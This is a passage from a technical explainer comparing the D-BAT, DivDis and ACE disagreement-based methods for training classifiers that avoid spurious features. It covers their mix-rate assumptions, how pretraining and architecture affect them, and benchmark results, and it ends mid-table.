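| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | Other CIFAR-10 classes | 50.0% | 58.0% |
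| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | Not tested | | |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | Art pictures | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | Another hospital | 80.3% | 88.8% |

Ordinary training did little better than guessing on the completely correlated datasets. (Chance is 20% instead of 10% in the second Coloured MNIST test because the researchers removed the digits 5 to 9 from the training and test data.) D-BAT learned the shapes of digits and clothes well, even when the unlabelled images showed objects that were in neither the training nor the test data. It had more trouble with vehicles, where its gain fell from 23 points to 8 when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other classes instead of cars and trucks.

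Of the other three datasets, D-BAT improved accuracy most on Camelyon17. It reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital. With unlabelled images from a different hospital, as in the DivDis experiment, it reached 88.8%, compared with 90.4% for DivDis. On Waterbirds it gained 2.7 points, but this gain is in overall accuracy and cannot be compared with the worst-group scores for JTT or DivDis. It gained almost nothing on Office-Home, where no single known shortcut explains the errors.

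All of these results used labelled validation data to choose between the two models. In the three completely correlated datasets, the validation images had random colours or digits, like the test images. The balanced Waterbirds validation set also supplied the unlabelled photographs. For Camelyon17, the validation labels came from a hospital that was in neither the training nor the test data. D-BAT doesn't need target labels to train its models, but its published scores depend on labels that a designer with only the source data would not have.

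Pagliardini and colleagues used the same validation data to choose α. For Waterbirds, Office-Home and Camelyon17, they tried powers of ten and kept the value with the highest validation accuracy, averaged over both models. They chose 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, while some experiments with other datasets used values as high as 1. At α = 10⁻⁶, a photograph on which both models are 99% sure of the same answer adds only 0.000004 to the loss. Such a small penalty can matter only once the loss on the labelled data is almost zero, so it is not obvious how it produced a gain of 13 points on Camelyon17.

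Pagliardini and colleagues give two reasons for choosing small values. First, a large network can more easily find a way to disagree without using a new feature, for example by recognising which images are unlabelled. If both models are 90% confident on the desert images, an animal model would have an average penalty of 1.11 against the background model, while a model that recognised the desert camera and reversed every background prediction would have a penalty of only 0.198. Second, when the unlabelled data resemble the source data, h₁ is probably right about most of them, so a strong penalty would force h₂ into errors.

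Mishra and Liu describe the same conflict in the critic models that Rosenfeld and Garg use. A cow on grass can appear in both the source and the target data, so the critic has to agree with the classifier on the source copy and disagree on the target copy. Mishra and Liu train another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and multiply each target input's disagreement loss by the estimated probability that it came from the target data. A desert photograph that is equally likely to have come from either set then gets a weight of about one half. This weighting gave tighter error bounds that were still reliable, but Mishra and Liu did not design it for training models like D-BAT's.

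### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Suppose two models both fit the source labels, but one gives a desert photograph a 90% probability of "cow" and the other gives it 10%. The source labels are consistent with either answer. Averaging the two predictions gives 50%, so the combined prediction is uncertain even though each model is confident. Its entropy is 0.693, the maximum for two classes. If both models had given "cow" a 90% probability, the entropy would be 0.325.

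An ordinary ensemble often misses this kind of uncertainty, because members that rely on the same simple feature all give the same confident answer wherever that feature is present.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. The unlabelled data were the digits 2 to 9, with some random cropping. The researchers then blended an image of a zero with an image of a one using the formula t · one + (1 − t) · zero, for t between −1 and 2. Values of 0 and 1 give the original digits, values between 0 and 1 give mixtures, and values below 0 or above 1 give images unlike either digit. Ordinary pairs were uncertain only about mixtures near the boundary between the classes, while D-BAT pairs were also uncertain about the images unlike either digit. All the pairs had a test accuracy of about 99%.

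A larger test used ensembles of four networks trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as unlabelled data and α = 0.2. The networks were then tested on images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. An ordinary ensemble often gave its chosen class a probability above 0.9. So did MC-Dropout, which averages predictions from one network while randomly switching off some of its units. D-BAT's probabilities were mostly below 0.7. Accuracy on the five training classes was 91.2% for D-BAT, 92% for the ordinary ensemble and 90.4% for MC-Dropout.

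The comparison favours D-BAT somewhat, because the other two methods were not given images from outside the training classes. Some of the improvement may come from the extra images rather than from how D-BAT uses them. But the CIFAR-100 test images differed from the unlabelled ones, so the networks had learned more than uncertainty about five particular classes.

The average's uncertainty can mislead in two ways. D-BAT penalises agreement on an unlabelled photograph whether or not h₁ is right about it. If h₁ already uses the animal, h₂ may learn to contradict it on clear photographs, which makes the average uncertain about them. If h₂ has learned to recognise the desert camera, the uncertainty indicates only where a photograph comes from. This is useful for detecting unfamiliar data, but it doesn't help a designer find the photographs on which animal and background conflict.

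Agreement between the models can be just as misleading. Suppose the source photographs of cows were all taken in the morning and those of camels in the evening, so that time of day is a second spurious feature. One model might learn the background and the other the time of day. Both would then confidently classify a photograph of a camel on grass in the morning as a cow.

The uncertainty also varies between training runs on inputs that resemble neither the labelled nor the unlabelled data. In the test with blended digits, the entropy of D-BAT pairs differed widely between runs when the blending weight was below zero or above one. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that the loss does not directly train the models to be uncertain about such images, and that two models can differ in many ways.

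Low disagreement over a whole target set is weak evidence of low error if training has made it hard for models to disagree there. DANN and similar methods make source and target features hard to tell apart, so a critic that uses those features can hardly agree with the classifier on source data while disagreeing on target data, even if the classifier makes many target errors. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound, when computed with critics that used only the classifier's output scores, held in only 75% of tests on classifiers trained this way, compared with 98.9% of tests on other classifiers.

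## How the unlabelled data and the network decide what is learned

Two classifiers that each answer "cow" half the time have a DivDis penalty of zero only if they disagree on half of the unlabelled photographs, and a D-BAT penalty of zero only if they disagree on all of them. Neither fraction depends on the actual mix rate, which is 0.4 for the desert camera and would be different for a camera on a farm. If the actual mix rate is far from the one a loss assumes, some other pair of classifiers can have a lower penalty than an animal classifier and a background classifier.

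### The mix rate that each loss assumes

Let A be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and let B be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. Write a and b for the shares of target photographs with A = 1 and B = 1, and c for the covariance of A and B, which is P(A = 1, B = 1) − ab. The covariance is positive if cows stand on grass more often than they would by chance. The two kinds of conflict have the probabilities

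P(A = 1, B = 0) = a(1 − b) − c and P(A = 0, B = 1) = (1 − a)b − c.

The mix rate r is their sum:

r = r* − 2c, where r* = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

Here r* is the mix rate the data would have if animal and background were independent. Two binary features are independent exactly when their covariance is zero. The correct pair of heads, one following the animal and the other the background, therefore has zero mutual information only if r = r*. The D-BAT penalty is zero only if both models are certain of their answers and disagree on every photograph, so the correct pair can have zero penalty only at a mix rate of 1.

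The table shows the penalty for the correct pair when both features are balanced, so r* is 0.5. The DivDis column assumes that the heads have full confidence. The D-BAT column assumes 90% confidence, because at full confidence a single agreement makes the penalty infinite.

| Mix rate | Covariance | DivDis mutual information (nats) | D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.368 | 1.56 |
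| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.131 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | −0.125 | 0.131 | 0.58 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.693 | 0.20 |

For balanced features, the mutual information at mix rate r is ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). At r = 0.1 this is 0.693 − 0.230 − 0.095 = 0.368, more than half the penalty for two identical heads. At the same mix rate, the models agree on nine photographs in ten, so the D-BAT penalty is 0.9 × 1.715 + 0.1 × 0.198 = 1.56.

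At a mix rate of 0.1, animal and background conflict on only 100 of 1,000 photographs. To reach zero mutual information, the heads would have to disagree on another 400, all showing cows on grass or camels on sand, and one head would be wrong about each. D-BAT would need 900 such disagreements.

The value of r* depends on the class shares. It is 0.5 if at least one of the features is balanced, but 0.32 if 80% of the photographs show camels and 80% show sand. Daniels and colleagues calculated r* for altered versions of the usual benchmarks. In their CelebA-CC data with a mix rate of 0.5, 86% of the people had dark hair and 62% were women, which gives an r* of 0.59. Raising the mix rate to 0.75 also changed the class shares, and r* became 0.75, so the correct pair was independent at that mix rate but not at 0.5.

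DivDis's other penalty, L_reg, penalizes even the correct pair of heads when the two features have different class proportions. In the Waterbirds-CC target data, 79% of the birds are landbirds but only half of the backgrounds are land. If the designer expects 79% landbirds, the head that predicts the background has an L_reg of about 0.2.

### Proper scoring

Daniels and colleagues describe this problem with a term from forecasting theory. A scoring rule is *proper* if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. By analogy, a disagreement loss is proper if no pair of classifiers has a lower loss than the correct pair. They proved that the DivDis loss is proper only at r* and the D-BAT loss only at a mix rate of 1. The loss for their own method, ACE, is proper as long as the designer doesn't overestimate the mix rate.

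A search that always finds the lowest loss can return the correct pair only if the loss is proper. Even then, it may return another pair that ties with the correct one. The ordinary loss on the source labels is proper, since an animal classifier and a background classifier both fit them perfectly, but two background classifiers fit them perfectly too. Disagreement losses can also have ties. If the time of day is a second spurious feature, balanced and independent of the background in the desert, a background head and a time-of-day head also have zero mutual information.

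An experiment with a different loss, the entropy of a network's predictions, shows that networks with nearly equal losses can differ widely in accuracy. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, adapted a trained image classifier to blurred photographs by minimising this entropy, which requires no labels. Five runs that differed only in their random seed ended with entropies between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy.

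The proofs by Daniels and colleagues consider the disagreement penalty without the source labels. In training, a pair that contradicts the source labels also has a high cross-entropy, so an improper penalty may do little harm if its weight is small. They also point out that gradient descent does not search all possible classifiers. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the mix rate matters in practice.

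### Rotating boundaries in a plane

Benoit and colleagues presented the most detailed experiments on this question at ICLR 2024. They describe unlabelled data by the *spurious ratio*, the share of inputs on which the spurious and the intended rule agree. Their values appear below as mix rates, which equal 1 minus the spurious ratio.

Benoit and colleagues began with a task that Lee and colleagues had used to observe how DivDis separates its heads. The source points lie in the upper left and lower right quadrants of a square. The intended rule has a vertical boundary, and the spurious rule has a horizontal one. Benoit and colleagues assumed that the first classifier had learned the spurious rule, and calculated which straight boundary each method would give a second classifier. To compare the losses fairly, they used a sequential version of DivDis that keeps the first classifier fixed, as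 D-BAT does.

| Mix rate | New classifier from D-BAT | New classifier from sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended rule | Diagonal boundary, correct on half of the conflicts |
| 0.75 | Spurious rule reversed | Boundary at 56° to the horizontal, correct on two thirds of the conflicts |
| 0.5 | Spurious rule reversed | Intended rule |

The results for DivDis follow from counting disagreements. The new classifier has to disagree with the first on half of all unlabelled points while still fitting the source labels, so the disagreements all fall in the two quadrants where the rules conflict. If every unlabelled point is a conflict, the new classifier contradicts the first on half of them and repeats its errors on the other half. In general, if a share r of the unlabelled points are conflicts, the new classifier gets 1/(2r) of the conflicts right, which reaches 100% when r falls to 0.5.

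In the D-BAT result at lower mix rates, the second classifier learns a reversed spurious rule, which gets every source label wrong. In the cow example, it would call every cow on grass a camel. Benoit and colleagues assume in their proof that each classifier gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Any agreement with the first classifier then has an infinite penalty, and only the complete reversal has a finite one, so they conclude that D-BAT learns the reversal whatever the training loss. This works only if the training loss is finite, as the error rate is. Cross-entropy would also be infinite for a classifier that is certain and wrong. The reversed rule also lies outside F*, the set of functions that fit the source data, so the discrepancy bound that motivates D-BAT does not apply to it.

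With less extreme probabilities, the outcome depends on α, the weight of the D-BAT penalty. If the mix rate is 0.5 and the models are always 90% confident, the intended rule has a source loss of 0.105 and a penalty of 0.957, while the reversed spurious rule has a source loss of 2.303 and a penalty of 0.198. The reversed rule has the lower total only if α is above about 2.9. Pagliardini and colleagues used values of 1 or less. This may be why D-BAT reached 94.8% on their images of digits and clothes even though the digit conflicted with the clothing on only half of the unlabelled images.

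Benoit and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points. In theory, the D-BAT boundary should jump to the reversed rule as soon as the mix rate drops below 1, but in the experiment it rotated gradually. A small neural network, which is not limited to straight boundaries, behaved similarly. At mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5, it misclassified source points when trained with D-BAT but not with DivDis.

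This difference affects what a designer can find out without target labels. When the mix rate is wrong for D-BAT, accuracy on the source data may fall, which would alert the designer. DivDis can fit all the source labels and still get about half of the conflicts wrong. Daniels and colleagues later found a matching pattern on benchmark datasets, where loss on held-out source data was strongly correlated with target performance for D-BAT but uncorrelated for DivDis.

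### The mix rate in image data

Benoit and colleagues next varied the mix rate in real images, using the composites of digits and vehicles. They trained a small convolutional network on source data in which digit and vehicle were completely correlated, and tested it on images in which the two were unrelated. D-BAT did best when digit and vehicle conflicted on every unlabelled image, and DivDis did best when they conflicted on half. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other mix rates. Both methods fell to chance as the mix rate approached zero, as they must when the unlabelled images contain no conflicts. Replacing the vehicles with coats and dresses gave a similar result.

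The researchers had set the penalty weight α high, at 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis, to see what happens when a network fully minimises the disagreement loss. To test whether a lower weight would let the source labels correct the mistake, they chose the best α separately for each mix rate on the images of digits and vehicles, using labelled validation data without the correlation. The best mix rate for each method stayed the same, and larger weights generally gave higher accuracy.

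The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, where hair colour is the intended feature and gender the spurious one. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Mix rate 1 | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| Sequential DivDis | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at its expected mix rate, but by less than two points. Class imbalance may partly explain the small margin. In the CelebA-CC data of Daniels and colleagues, only 2% of the people were blond when the mix rate was 1, and r* was 0.96. The correct pair was therefore close to independent, even though hair colour and gender always indicated different labels. However, the two teams may have built their target sets differently.

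Daniels and colleagues also repeated the comparison on six image and text datasets with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They measured how well the two heads learned both the intended and the spurious feature. DivDis did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both got worse as the mix rate moved away from these values. The dependence on the mix rate therefore extends beyond one team's code and beyond composite digits.

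D-BAT had a low median score at every mix rate in this replication. Daniels and colleagues suggest that it has trouble when neither feature is clearly simpler than the other. The first network may then use a mixture of animal and background, and training a second network to disagree with it does not teach the second network to classify by the animal alone.

### Why disagreement alone does not select the intended feature

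Even at the ideal mix rate, a disagreement loss measures only how often classifiers agree, and there are up to 2^1,000 ways to label 1,000 target photographs with two classes. Benoit and colleagues proved that training many classifiers does not solve this problem. For N unlabelled inputs, there can be 2N − 1 classifiers of which no two agree on more than half of the inputs and none is right on more than half.

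A case with N = 4 shows how this is possible. Suppose the four photographs show, in order, a cow, a cow, a camel and a camel. The seven rows of labels below are very different from one another, but six of them have two correct labels and the last has none.

| Classifier | Photograph 1 (cow) | Photograph 2 (cow) | Photograph 3 (camel) | Photograph 4 (camel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cow | Cow | Cow | Cow |
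| 2 | Camel | Camel | Camel | Camel |
| 3 | Cow | Camel | Cow | Camel |
| 4 | Camel | Cow | Camel | Cow |
| 5 | Cow | Camel | Camel | Cow |
| 6 | Camel | Cow | Cow | Camel |
| 7 | Camel | Camel | Cow | Cow |

The proof uses the Hadamard code, a construction from coding theory, to produce such tables for larger N. It shows that these classifiers can exist, but not that training would find them. Real networks tend to learn rules with some structure, and Benoit and colleagues tested whether they still do under a disagreement loss.

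Their measure, the *agreement score*, is how often two networks agree on new images after being trained from different starting points on images labelled by the same rule. A high score means that the network architecture learns the rule consistently. For a CIFAR-10 task that divided the ten classes into two sets of five, the correct labels scored 0.83, while labels that were correct on the source data but random elsewhere scored 0.63. The rules that D-BAT and DivDis found scored 0.82 and 0.81, so they were far from random. But their test accuracy was only 60.1% and 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

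The disagreement loss had therefore led the network to another rule that suited its architecture, rather than the intended one. Whether a network easily learns the intended feature depends on its design and on what it has learned before.

### Architecture and pretraining

Benoit and colleagues tried ten combinations of architecture and pretraining to measure this dependence, and the table shows seven of them. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to each other. MoCo-v2, MAE and Dino are methods for pretraining on the large ImageNet collection without using its labels. The Waterbirds-CC figures are worst-group accuracies and the Office-Home figures are averages. Figures for DivDis are for the better of two heads, and those for D-BAT are for the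 second network.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B/16, none | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
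| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT-B/16, Dino | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

The best network beat the second best by 10 to about 20 points, depending on the dataset and the method. No network was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of the best network, since the MAE transformer had the highest ImageNet score of the pretrained networks but was never the best on either dataset.

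On Waterbirds-CC, the effects of pretraining and disagreement clearly depended on each other. With labelled pretraining, DivDis raised the worst-group accuracy of ResNet-50 by 40 points but lowered that of the vision transformer by 10. The 70.5% for ResNet-50 is below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported, but Benoit and colleagues turned off data augmentation and used a different copy of the dataset.

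Office-Home is weaker evidence about disagreement losses. With ordinary training, accuracy ranged from 5.1% to 75.9% across networks. D-BAT added only 3.3 points to the best network, and DivDis lowered its accuracy. Most of the differences on this dataset come from pretraining, with or without a disagreement loss.

In a separate test on Waterbirds, Benoit and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with and without pretraining on ImageNet labels. Pretraining raised DivDis's worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 81.3% and D-BAT's from 25.3% to 59.1%. The rules' agreement scores stayed between 0.86 and 0.91, which is high, so both versions of the network had found rules they could learn consistently, but only the pretrained one had found a rule that depended mainly on the birds. This is probably because a network trained to classify ImageNet's many animals already has internal features for them, so it can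 easily learn a rule based on birds when the loss discourages the background rule.

More recent work suggests that suitable pretraining can work well without a disagreement loss. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a pretraining method that makes a network's representation insensitive to the background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was above 90% when bird type and background were completely correlated, and almost the same when the correlation was 95%. However, unlike DivDis and D-BAT, the method requires the designer to know in advance that the background is the spurious feature.

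### Unlabelled data that suit one network and not another

The relevant mix rate for D-BAT depends on the choice of network. It is the share of unlabelled examples on which the intended feature conflicts with whatever the first network has learned, and two architectures can learn different spurious rules from the same source data.

Benoit and colleagues built an example with the two sets of five CIFAR-10 classes. They found two spurious rules for dividing the images. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without convolutions, learned one especially readily, and ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, readily learned the other. Both rules matched the correct labels on the roughly 12,000 source images. The researchers then selected about 24,000 unlabelled images in two ways. In one set, the MLP's rule was wrong on every image and ResNet18's rule was wrong on half. In the other set,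 ResNet18's rule was wrong on every image and the MLP's rule was wrong on half.

| D-BAT test accuracy | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's rule always wrong, ResNet18's rule wrong on half | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's rule always wrong, MLP's rule wrong on half | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The source data were the same in all four tests. With the unlabelled images in the top row, the first MLP learned a rule that was always wrong on them, so contradicting it gave the intended answers. For ResNet18, the mix rate on the same images was 0.5, and the D-BAT penalty pushed the new network away from many correct answers as well as wrong ones. When the researchers gradually changed one unlabelled set into the other, the accuracies also changed gradually.

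This case was constructed, much like an attack on one architecture, and it shows how large the effect can be rather than how often it occurs. The effect was less symmetrical when Benoit and colleagues replaced the MLP with a vision transformer, which still reached 68.1% with the unfavourable data. They did not run the experiment with DivDis because its heads train together, leaving no fixed first rule to construct the data around.

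A designer may therefore need more than a good estimate of how often animal and background conflict. If the first network has learned the time of day, the mix rate that matters for D-BAT is the one between animal and time of day.

### More than two classifiers

Training more classifiers could raise the chance that one finds the intended feature by luck, but when Benoit and colleagues tested this, it helped far less than choosing a better network. They used the second-best network for each method and dataset. On Waterbirds-CC, the best DivDis head had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five. D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth classifiers each reached about 45%, compared with 57.1% for its second. On Office-Home, adding classifiers raised D-BAT's accuracy by less than a point and lowered DivDis's by almost three points.

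DivDis got worse with many more heads. The loss in these experiments averages the penalty over all pairs, and 64 heads form 2,016 pairs, so each pair's penalty has very little weight. Early tests suggested that training did not minimise the penalty well with more than about eight heads. Benoit and colleagues propose penalising the worst pair instead of averaging over all pairs.

Lee and colleagues got better results with four heads than with two on their collages, which contained four features that predicted the label. The benefit of extra heads may depend on how many features of similar difficulty the data contain.

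Neither loss helped much in a larger test. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained groups of five models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using drawings and other unusual renderings of objects as unlabelled data. On slightly corrupted photographs, the five models averaged 1.04 different answers per image with either D-BAT or DivDis, compared with 1.09 for five independently trained models. D-BAT's models disagreed more on photographs from a separate collection, with 1.91 different answers per image compared with 1.23. But on a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers often get wrong, averaging the five predictions gave 37.8% accuracy for D-BAT and 36.3% for DivDis, no better than the 37.9% of a single model.

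Rubinstein and colleagues also report that the choice of unlabelled dataset made little difference, which seems to contradict Benoit and colleagues. Differences in set-up could explain this. Rubinstein and colleagues trained only the last two layers of a pretrained network, so the models had less freedom to learn different features. If a penalty hardly changes the models' answers, the data it is applied to will hardly matter either. ImageNet also has no single known spurious feature whose mix rate they could have varied.

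The paper's own variant, which penalises agreement on difficult training images, did benefit from more models. Its accuracy on the same difficult photographs rose from 43.0% with five models to 50.6% with fifty. These figures are for the models' averaged predictions, so they do not show that any single model learned an intended feature that the first five had missed.

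## Asking for disagreement on only some inputs: ACE

The DivDis and D-BAT losses each suit one particular mix rate, and neither can be adjusted for a different one. In ACE, which Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025, the designer chooses a lower bound on the mix rate, and the loss trains two heads to disagree on that share of the target inputs. It places no constraint on the rest.

ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used it for an agent that plays a simple platform game. In the training levels the coin is always at the far right, so the rewards fit both "get the coin" and "go right". The same problem arises when an animal and its background are completely correlated. The 2025 paper describes ACE for classifiers.

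### How ACE selects inputs

Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities that the two heads give to "cow" for a target photograph x. The heads can disagree in two directions: the first says "cow" and the second "camel", or the reverse. ACE scores every photograph in both directions, using p₁(1 − p₂) for the first and (1 − p₁)p₂ for the second. It then selects the k highest-scoring photographs in each direction (the "top k") and minimises

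L_ACE = (1/k) Σ_{x in S₁} [ −log p₁(x) − log(1 − p₂(x)) ] + (1/k) Σ_{x in S₂} [ −log(1 − p₁(x)) − log p₂(x) ],

where S₁ and S₂ are the two selected sets. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a weight, to the heads' cross-entropy on the source labels.

Suppose there are 100 desert photographs and the designer sets the bound to 0.10. Ten photographs must show a disagreement, five in each direction, so k is 5. The table shows the scores of five photographs early in training.

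| Photograph | p₁ | p₂ | Score for "cow, camel" | Score for "camel, cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Cow on sand | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Another cow on sand | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Camel on grass | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Camel on sand | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

If the cow in the second row is among the top five for "cow, camel", it adds −log 0.70 − log 0.60 = 0.87 to the sum for that direction. Training raises p₁ and lowers p₂ for this photograph, so the first head moves towards the animal rule and the second towards the background rule. The cow on grass has low scores in both directions and does not enter the loss, whereas D-BAT would penalise the heads for agreeing on it.

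A photograph's loss is minus the logarithm of its score, so the highest-scoring photographs have the lowest loss. ACE has no target labels, so it starts with these photographs, where the heads are already closest to disagreeing. CVaR DRO instead trains only on the examples with the highest losses, which makes sense when the labels are known.

A weakness of this starting point is that if the two heads begin almost identical, ACE selects the photographs for which their predictions are least certain. Both scores are then close to p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. These photographs may be cows on sand, but if both heads make confident predictions from the background, they may just as well be blurred photographs whose background is hard to see.

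### When the loss is proper

Daniels and colleagues proved that the ACE loss is proper if and only if the bound for each direction is no higher than the actual share of inputs that conflict in that direction. When this condition holds, no pair of classifiers has a lower loss than the correct pair.

At the desert camera's mix rate of 0.4, the 100 photographs include 20 cows on sand and 20 camels on grass. A fully confident animal head and background head give each of these a score of 1 in one direction, and every other photograph a score of 0. The top five in each direction are therefore real conflicts, and the loss is −log 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. This holds for any bound up to 0.40. At a bound of 0.50, ACE has to select 25 photographs in each direction, and at least five of each 25 show an animal on its usual background. The correct pair of heads now has a positive loss, while a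 pair that also disagrees on photographs without a real conflict can have a loss of zero.

A bound of zero is always safe in this sense, but it does not push the heads to disagree. A low bound has a similar problem, because many pairs of rules can satisfy it. Splitting the bound evenly between the two directions of disagreement excludes some of these pairs. Of the four rules that fit the cow and camel labels, only the animal rule and the background rule disagree in both directions. The animal rule and the rule that outputs "cow" if there is a cow or grass disagree only about camels on grass, so that pair cannot meet the requirement of five "cow, camel" photographs.

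The proof assumes that ACE selects from the whole target set, but each training step in the image experiments used only 64 target inputs. With a bound of 0.05 per direction, rounding down gives three inputs per direction. If the actual share of conflicts in each direction is also 0.05, about 37% of randomly drawn batches contain fewer than three conflicts in a given direction, and the heads have to disagree on some other inputs instead. A bound equal to the mix rate is therefore slightly too high in practice.

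### Unequal groups

The condition applies to each direction separately, and real data are often far from balanced. These are the shares of the two kinds of conflict in three benchmarks when the total mix rate is 0.5:

| Dataset | More common conflict | Rarer conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Landbirds on water, 40% | Waterbirds on land, 10% |
| CelebA-CC | Dark-haired women, 49% | Blond men, 1% |
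| MultiNLI-CC | Contradictions without a negation word, 47% | Other sentence pairs with a negation word, 3% |

Splitting a bound of 0.5 evenly requires disagreement on 25% of inputs in each direction, which is too high for the rarer conflict in all three datasets. A bound of 0.1, or 5% per direction, is still too high for blond men and the rarer sentence pairs.

Daniels and colleagues therefore use a second version of the loss for these datasets, which sets one bound for both directions together, so the selected inputs can be split between the directions in any proportion. In their experiments, this version did better on the three imbalanced datasets, separate bounds did better on the balanced ones, and the choice made a large difference. The designer needs some idea of how common the conflicts are and whether they are balanced.

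The combined bound also rules out fewer wrong answers. With 100 desert photographs and a combined bound of 0.10, ten camels on grass are enough to satisfy the loss, so the animal rule paired with the "cow or grass" rule has a loss of zero. The other five possible pairs of the four rules also have zero loss. Raising the bound above 0.20 excludes four of the six pairs, but the pair of mixed rules still ties with the correct pair because the two mixed rules disagree on all 40 conflicts.

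### The rising schedule

ACE starts the bound at zero and raises it toward its full value by the same amount after every epoch. The heads can first learn to fit the source labels, and then have to disagree on a few photographs before they have to disagree on many.

Pseudo-labelling methods use similar schedules because early predictions are often wrong and training on them makes the errors permanent. In ACE, raising the bound gradually also limits the damage from setting it too high. When Daniels and colleagues removed the schedule, accuracy with a bound of 0.5 fell substantially at low mix rates, but with a bound of 0.1 the schedule made only a modest difference. The schedule probably helps because the heads learn the two features while the bound is still low enough for real conflicts to satisfy it.

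### Why confident labels move the boundary

For the selected photographs, ACE treats the heads' tentative answers as certain labels, called *hard pseudo-labels*. For example, a cow on sand with p₂ = 0.40 gets the label "camel" for the second head.

The loss is 1.39 for a photograph to which both heads give a probability of 0.5, and 0.02 for one on which both heads are 99% sure of opposite answers. The loss is therefore high when a boundary passes close to the selected photographs. Suppose the second head's boundary cuts through a dense cluster of similar cows on sand. Training pushes the selected ones towards "camel", and because the network represents their neighbours similarly, the neighbours' probabilities move too. Some of the neighbours enter the top five in the next step. The boundary keeps moving until it reaches a region with few photographs, where few of them have probabilities near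 0.5.

This helps only if the gaps between clusters coincide with the gaps between features, which is called the cluster assumption. It would be reasonable for cows on sand and camels on grass, but less so for animals at the edge of the desert, where grass gradually gives way to sand. One of the ACE benchmarks satisfies the assumption by design. Lee and colleagues had spread points evenly over the four quadrants of a plane, but Daniels and colleagues replaced them with a tight cluster in the middle of each quadrant, so a boundary between the clusters has almost no points near it.

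### Results at different mix rates

The main experiment was the six-dataset comparison that also showed how DivDis and D-BAT depend on the mix rate. Three of the datasets are simple and balanced: the points on a plane, and the composites that combine a handwritten digit with either clothing or a vehicle. The others are Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and the two-class version of MultiNLI-CC. Daniels and colleagues ran ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 (ACE 0.1 and ACE 0.5). They scored each method by how much its two heads improved on ordinary training at capturing both features.

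ACE did better than the other methods when its bound was below the actual mix rate but reasonably close to it. ACE 0.5 lost this advantage at mix rates of 0.1 and 0.25, as the scoring result predicts. At a mix rate of 0.1, 10 of 100 photographs are conflicts, but the loss requires the heads to disagree on 50, so one head has to be wrong about each of the 40 that aren't conflicts.

The failure seems to matter less on realistic data. On Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC, ACE 0.5 roughly matched or beat every other method's worst-group accuracy across the range of mix rates. Its weakness at low mix rates therefore probably comes mainly from the three simple datasets, where it split its bound between the directions.

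The comparison favoured ACE in some ways. Learning the spurious feature, which a designer would normally discard, counts as much towards the score as learning the intended one. The score therefore understates the practical value of DivDis on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, where DivDis learned the intended feature better than the spurious one, while ordinary training does the reverse. To keep total training time equal, each of D-BAT's two networks got half the epochs and half the batch size. Image models trained for only five epochs in all. Each result is an average of only three runs per dataset.

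### Waterbirds with its counterexamples

In the original version of Waterbirds, the background contradicts one label in twenty. These counterexamples help one head learn the birds but make it harder for the other to learn the background. Daniels and colleagues tested whether the heads would still separate, using the settings from the main experiment without the rising schedule.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
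|---|---|---|---|
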